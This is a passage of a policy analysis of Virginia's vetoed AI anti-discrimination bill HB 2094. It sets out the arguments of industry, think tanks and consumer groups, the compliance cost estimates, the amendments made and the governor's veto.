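The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted Virginia to identify which harms its existing laws missed before writing new ones. It made this request to the House subcommittee on 27 January and to Governor Youngkin on 19 February. It also told Youngkin that the bill "fails to harmonize" with the Virginia Human Rights Act, an anti-discrimination law, but did not name any conflicting provisions.

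The opponents' strongest argument was that a separate law for AI would add little to existing law. Thierer, who testified for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Virginia already banned discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations. On this view, an employer that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants is liable whether a recruiter or a computer rejects them.

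The argument is weaker on detecting bias, since applicants can hardly sue over bias they don't know about. Lenders had a better case, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles people to the reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, cited the act in its comment to the Virginia House of Delegates.

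The Chamber also objected that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's consumer privacy law, gave small businesses no explicit relief. This criticism was fair, because Colorado's 2024 act exempted some small businesses from the impact assessment, the risk management policy and the website disclosure, and Virginia dropped that exemption, according to *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a comparison by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The Chamber's figure that 98% of small businesses use AI-enabled tools is less helpful because it does not show how many would have been deployers under the bill, which excluded everyday tools such as spell checkers and spam filters.

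The Chamber and Thierer warned of a patchwork of state laws. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, quoted in the group's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), partly answered this concern by saying that a company could reuse an assessment it had completed for an equivalent law elsewhere. That would have saved some paperwork, but the company would still have had to check each state's definitions, because a hiring tool that assisted a recruiter could easily have been high-risk in Colorado and outside the law in Virginia.

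### The comparison with Europe, and the alternatives

Thierer called HB 2094 "essentially modelled after E.U. AI policy" and blamed that policy for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. The Washington think tank CSIS compared the bill with the EU's AI Act in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* and concluded that the differences far outweighed the similarities. CSIS found that the bill borrowed the act's four exceptions to the high-risk category and had very similar rules on marking synthetic content. But the act runs to almost 90,000 words, compared with the bill's 6,000, and regulates AI systems as products, which authorities can remove from the market.

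Some of Thierer's other descriptions do not match the bill. Deployers would have kept their assessments on file and needed nobody's approval to use a system, so companies would not have gone through a "permitting process". Thierer also objected to language about releasing only products that were "in the public interest", but in the passed bill that phrase appeared in an exemption for public health work.

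ALEC Action (2025), an advocacy group linked to a network of conservative state legislators, thought the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning. The definition of an AI system was that broad on its own, but the bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

ALEC Action and Thierer recommended Utah's approach instead. Utah set up an AI "learning laboratory", in which the state studies possible rules and signs agreements that relax existing ones while companies test new products. Thierer also preferred two narrower Virginia bills. HB 2411 would have let the Attorney General's office run programs against AI fraud, and HB 2554 would have required labels on AI-generated content. Neither bill dealt with discrimination in hiring, lending or housing.

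### What compliance would have cost

The best-known cost estimate came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that describes itself as centre-left. In an opinion article for Cardinal News on 19 March, its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, estimated that the bill would cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs for each model update. He attributed the figure to a recent analysis by the coalition but did not give its method or assumptions, how many businesses it covered, what each would spend, or whether the cost was annual. "Stakeholders" could mean only developers, or every employer, landlord and lender that used a high-risk system.

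The number of businesses affects the total cost estimate most. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains how economists estimated the cost of comparable rules in California. They multiplied the estimated hours each business would need by an hourly wage, then by the number of businesses. They estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. The rules on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810.

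California's rules differ from Virginia's, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale. At the combined cost per business, HB 2094 would have to cover between 7,300 and 10,100 businesses for the total to reach $290 million. If it covered 1,000, the first-year total would be $29 million to $40 million.

The privacy blogger Dissent (2025), in *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*, quoted a note from the law firm Jackson Lewis that gave a much smaller figure, "nearly $30 million" in compliance costs for AI developers. Both figures could be right if deployers bore nine-tenths of the cost, or one of them may have a misplaced decimal point.

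The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, estimated in January that it would cost a small business $10,000 to $500,000 a year and a large corporation possibly more than $10 million. The small-business range was too wide to help a firm much with its budget.

Kovacevich's remark about model updates was too broad. The bill required deployers to repeat an impact assessment only for a "significant update", which the January substitute defined as one that significantly changed a system's use or key functions and created a new or foreseeable risk of discrimination. This does not show that the true cost was low. Rinehart calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and gives examples of federal agencies producing estimates that were far too high and far too low.

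### "Oppose unless amended"

Consumer Reports (2025), the nonprofit that tests products, wrote to the Senate General Laws and Technology Committee on 11 February. It supported the bill's aim but opposed the bill unless senators amended it. Its letter gave examples of the kind of software that concerned it. One résumé screener had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as two predictors of good job performance. Another assessment gave high marks for English to someone who had answered entirely in German. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America also opposed the bill unless it was amended, in a joint letter to all senators on 16 February.

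Consumer groups' most serious objection was that companies would decide for themselves whether the bill applied. An employer could conclude that its recruiter had considered a software ranking carefully enough that the ranking was not the "principal basis" for a decision, and then not notify applicants. Applicants would not know that software had ranked them, and the Attorney General would have little reason to check the employer's conclusion.

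Consumer Reports cited some evidence for this from New York City, where Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools and defines a substantial factor in similar terms. Cornell University researchers had found very little compliance with the law and partly blamed that definition. Low compliance is hard to interpret, because an employer that has done nothing may be breaking the law or may fall outside it. But enforcers face the same difficulty, which supports the consumer groups' point.

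Consumer Reports wanted to delete "specifically intended", which it thought would let a developer avoid the law by marketing its product as an aid to decisions. It also wanted to replace the principal basis test with Colorado's wording, which required only that the AI output "assists in" a decision and could alter the outcome. Under that wording, the employer would have been covered even if the recruiter had read every application. The change would also have covered many more businesses, which would have made ALEC Action's complaint about the bill's breadth much stronger.

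EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to stop excluding people who act in a "commercial or employment context" from the definition of a consumer. They wanted the bill to protect workers, such as a warehouse employee whose employer uses AI to decide whom to dismiss. Deleting the exclusion might not have protected that employee, because the House had already narrowed "employment" to "access to employment".

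Consumer Reports was particularly concerned that the secrecy exemptions let a company withhold trade secrets from the Attorney General, who was the only enforcer and did not compete with the company. It wanted to end companies' ability to do this and to delete the vague category of "other confidential or proprietary information".

Consumer Reports also questioned the exemptions for whole industries. It did not see why HIPAA, a privacy law, should excuse health care companies from a law about discrimination. After the bill passed, EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) described insurers and health care providers as entirely exempt. That was nearly true of insurers but slightly overstated for health care, where most exemptions depended on how a business used AI.

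The consumer groups also disliked the duty of care. They wanted the bill to ban discriminatory AI tools outright, and not to presume that a company had taken reasonable care just because it had completed the required paperwork. Consumer Reports feared that a company could comply with HB 2094 while breaking employment law, which would confuse juries, and that courts might eventually apply the bill's weaker standard in civil rights cases. The Chamber also worried about the overlap with existing law, but because it thought businesses would face duplicate rules.

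The remaining requests were more specific:

- Consumer Reports wanted developers to test for disparate impact before sale and to keep products off the market if they failed.
- It wanted deployers to notify people whenever a high-risk system helped decide about them, even if they never interacted with it.
- Both letters asked senators to delete the exception that let a company refuse an appeal in the consumer's "best interest". Consumer Reports noted that people who did not want an appeal could simply not file one.
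- Consumer Reports wanted to remove the cure period, because the Attorney General could already drop weak cases.
- EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America wanted people to be able to sue.

Consumer Reports wrote in its letter that developers had only documentation duties. This appears to be a mistake, because the House committee had added a developer duty of care in January, and Consumer Reports criticised that duty elsewhere in the same letter.

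The letters also came late. Consumer Reports sent its letter the day before the Senate committee approved what became the final text. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America sent theirs four days after that vote, and the passed bill included none of the eight changes they proposed.

### Supporters and Maldonado's bargaining

The Transparency Coalition supported the bill from its first committee hearing. Its analyst Adam Cappio praised the broad definition of algorithmic discrimination. Cappio also thought that naming the NIST and ISO standards made it clear to companies how to comply. That partly answers Thierer's complaint about vague terms, but companies could not use the standards to determine whether a system was high-risk, which was the least clear part of the bill.

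In *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*, Andrews reported Cappio's reservation that the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers. Cappio still considered the deployers' duties reasonable in practice. CSIS counted three main obligations for deployers and two for developers, whereas the EU act puts most of the burden on developers. CSIS asked readers to imagine a public school trying to implement a highly technical 50-page ISO standard. HB 2094 did not apply to government bodies such as public schools, but it would have covered a private school or a small landlord.

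Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate committee on 12 February that they supported the amended version of the bill, so businesses were not united against it. Andrews does not report their reasons.

Maldonado told the same meeting that she had worked on the bill for more than a year with "tens and tens of stakeholders", and that everyone who had approached the senators had got some of what they wanted into the bill but not all of it. It is hard to find gains for consumer groups in the final text. The January substitute included independent audits and a public web page, which these groups would probably have welcomed, but both had been removed by the day she spoke.

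Maldonado later described the work as balancing perspectives that were "often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). The letters support her description on the definition of a high-risk system, because any change that satisfied one side would have worsened the other side's main objection.

### Requests that match changes in the text

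Some of the groups' requests resemble changes that lawmakers made, but that does not prove the requests caused the changes. In several cases, the dates or the drafting suggest another explanation.

Thierer's testimony of 27 January criticised "distributors" as one of several terms that would cause legal wrangling. The House committee's substitute removed distributors the same day, but it is time-stamped 11:36, so the drafters had probably made the cut before they saw the testimony.

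The Electronic Transactions Association asked lawmakers to take financial services off the list of consequential decisions. It argued that the category could include low-risk uses, such as AI that sorts a customer's expenses for tax purposes. Financial services stayed on the list, but the association got much of what it wanted because the final bill's broad exemption for banks extended to their service providers, which could include many payments companies. The request may well have come after the January substitute widened that exemption. The association's comment is addressed to "Chair Torian", who led the Appropriations Committee, and that committee took up the bill only after the substitute.

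Opponents complained in general terms about paperwork and cost. BSA, the trade group for business software companies, wrote to the Appropriations Committee on 28 January, the day after the audits appeared in the bill. By 12 February, lawmakers had dropped the audits and the public web page. Given the timing, BSA's letter may have contributed to the removal of the audits, but the audit provision's faulty drafting was reason enough to drop them.

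On 27 January, the Chamber asked for more relief for small businesses. The committee's substitute that day instead deleted the language that took a deployer's size into account, and no later version restored it.

Stefan Padfield of the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research objected that the definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Padfield argued that this would permit illegal racial preferences. The substitute kept the exclusion, which applied to widening the pool, not to choosing from it, and could not have legalised anything that other laws prohibited.

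### The campaign for a veto

The Chamber's letter to Youngkin is dated 19 February, the day the Senate passed the bill and a day before the House accepted the Senate's version. The R Street Institute (2025) followed on 20 February and ALEC Action on 28 February, both before the bill reached the governor on 11 March.

R Street's letter linked the bill to national politics, citing President Trump's January order on removing barriers to American AI leadership and Vice President Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, which warned against excessive regulation. Its prediction of "frivolous litigation" was its weakest point, since only the Attorney General could bring a case under the act.

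Besides the cost estimate, Kovacevich's March article warned that Virginia could turn from "an AI hub into a ghost town". Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive and Democratic congressional aide, thought that Nvidia and Google could absorb the expense but startups could not, and wanted the state to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead. The estimated cost equalled about 17% of the article's $1.71 billion figure for the value of Virginia's AI sector. The article also predicted, without giving legal grounds, that courts would probably dismantle the law, and said, correctly as it turned out, that Colorado lawmakers were already thinking of weakening theirs.

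The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) repeated the opponents' case on 20 March. It also included Maldonado's response to the suggestion that Youngkin's AI task force was enough, which was that the task force was helpful but she wanted rules that "don't expire depending on who's in office". In a radio interview that week, she cited social media as an example of what happens when lawmakers fail to keep up with technology. She had also offered to keep working on the text before its 2026 effective date.

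In his veto message, Youngkin made the same points as the Chamber about existing law and small firms. Republicans commonly made these arguments about regulation, so the similarity does not show that the letters persuaded him.

Some of the bill's critics sounded less pleased with the veto than others. The next day, BSA (2025) urged caution about AI regulation but credited lawmakers with incorporating stakeholders' input and said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues". In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation*, EPIC (2025) welcomed the veto outright because it thought the bill would have been almost meaningless in practice. Consumer Reports told legislators to aim for a stronger bill. In *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, Jaisimha, whose coalition had wanted Youngkin to sign, told Andrews (2025) that he hoped the legislature would return to the issue in later sessions.
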